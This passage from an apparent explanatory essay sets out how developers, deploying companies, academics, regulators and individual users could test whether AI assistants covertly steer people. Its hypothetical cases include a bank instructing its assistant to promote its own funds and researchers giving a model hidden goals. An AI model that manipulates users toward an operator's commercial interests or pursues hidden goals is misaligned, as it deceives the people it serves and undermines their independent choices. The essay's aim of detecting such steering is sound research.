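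Some effects, such as a gradual change in the questions Mara thinks to ask, are too slow to show up in a single session, or in the week of Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. A better method would be to give a random half of a large group an assistant now, give the other half the same assistant a year later, and test everyone every few months. But the second group could easily use a different assistant while they waited, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the results came in.

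### Who could run them

Developers are best placed to run all five tests because they have the model, the records of its training and millions of users. They could randomly give some users a version trained differently and follow both groups for months. But they also have the most to lose from a bad result, so an outside body should agree on the measures with them in advance and have the right to publish what it finds.

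Companies that build on someone else's model can test the instructions they give it. A bank could run its assistant with and without the instruction to promote its funds and compare what customers choose. It could also measure how long a customer takes to leave, which requires no knowledge of AI.

Most developers sell access to their models, so academic researchers can give a model hidden goals, recruit 1,200 people and run the invented study for real. But they can't see the instructions a particular company gives its assistant, so even if they find no steering in the underlying model, the company may have added some.

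A regulator could close that gap with the legal power to demand the assistant's instructions and the results of internal experiments. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms hosting assistants could make operators register their commercial goals. An investigator could then look up the goal instead of guessing it from transcripts. Registration wouldn't catch an operator who lied, but a false registration is easier to prove than manipulation.

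Mara can run rough versions of some of these tests herself. She can ask about the two funds in separate new chats, once as someone who wants to switch and once as someone who wants to stay, and see whether the assistant agrees both times. Answers vary between chats, so she should repeat this several times. A week later, she can try explaining her choice, without the assistant, to a friend who asks awkward questions. She can also try moving her records somewhere else, preferably before she needs to. She can't discover on her own whether the assistant treats other people differently, or what its operator has instructed it to get from her.
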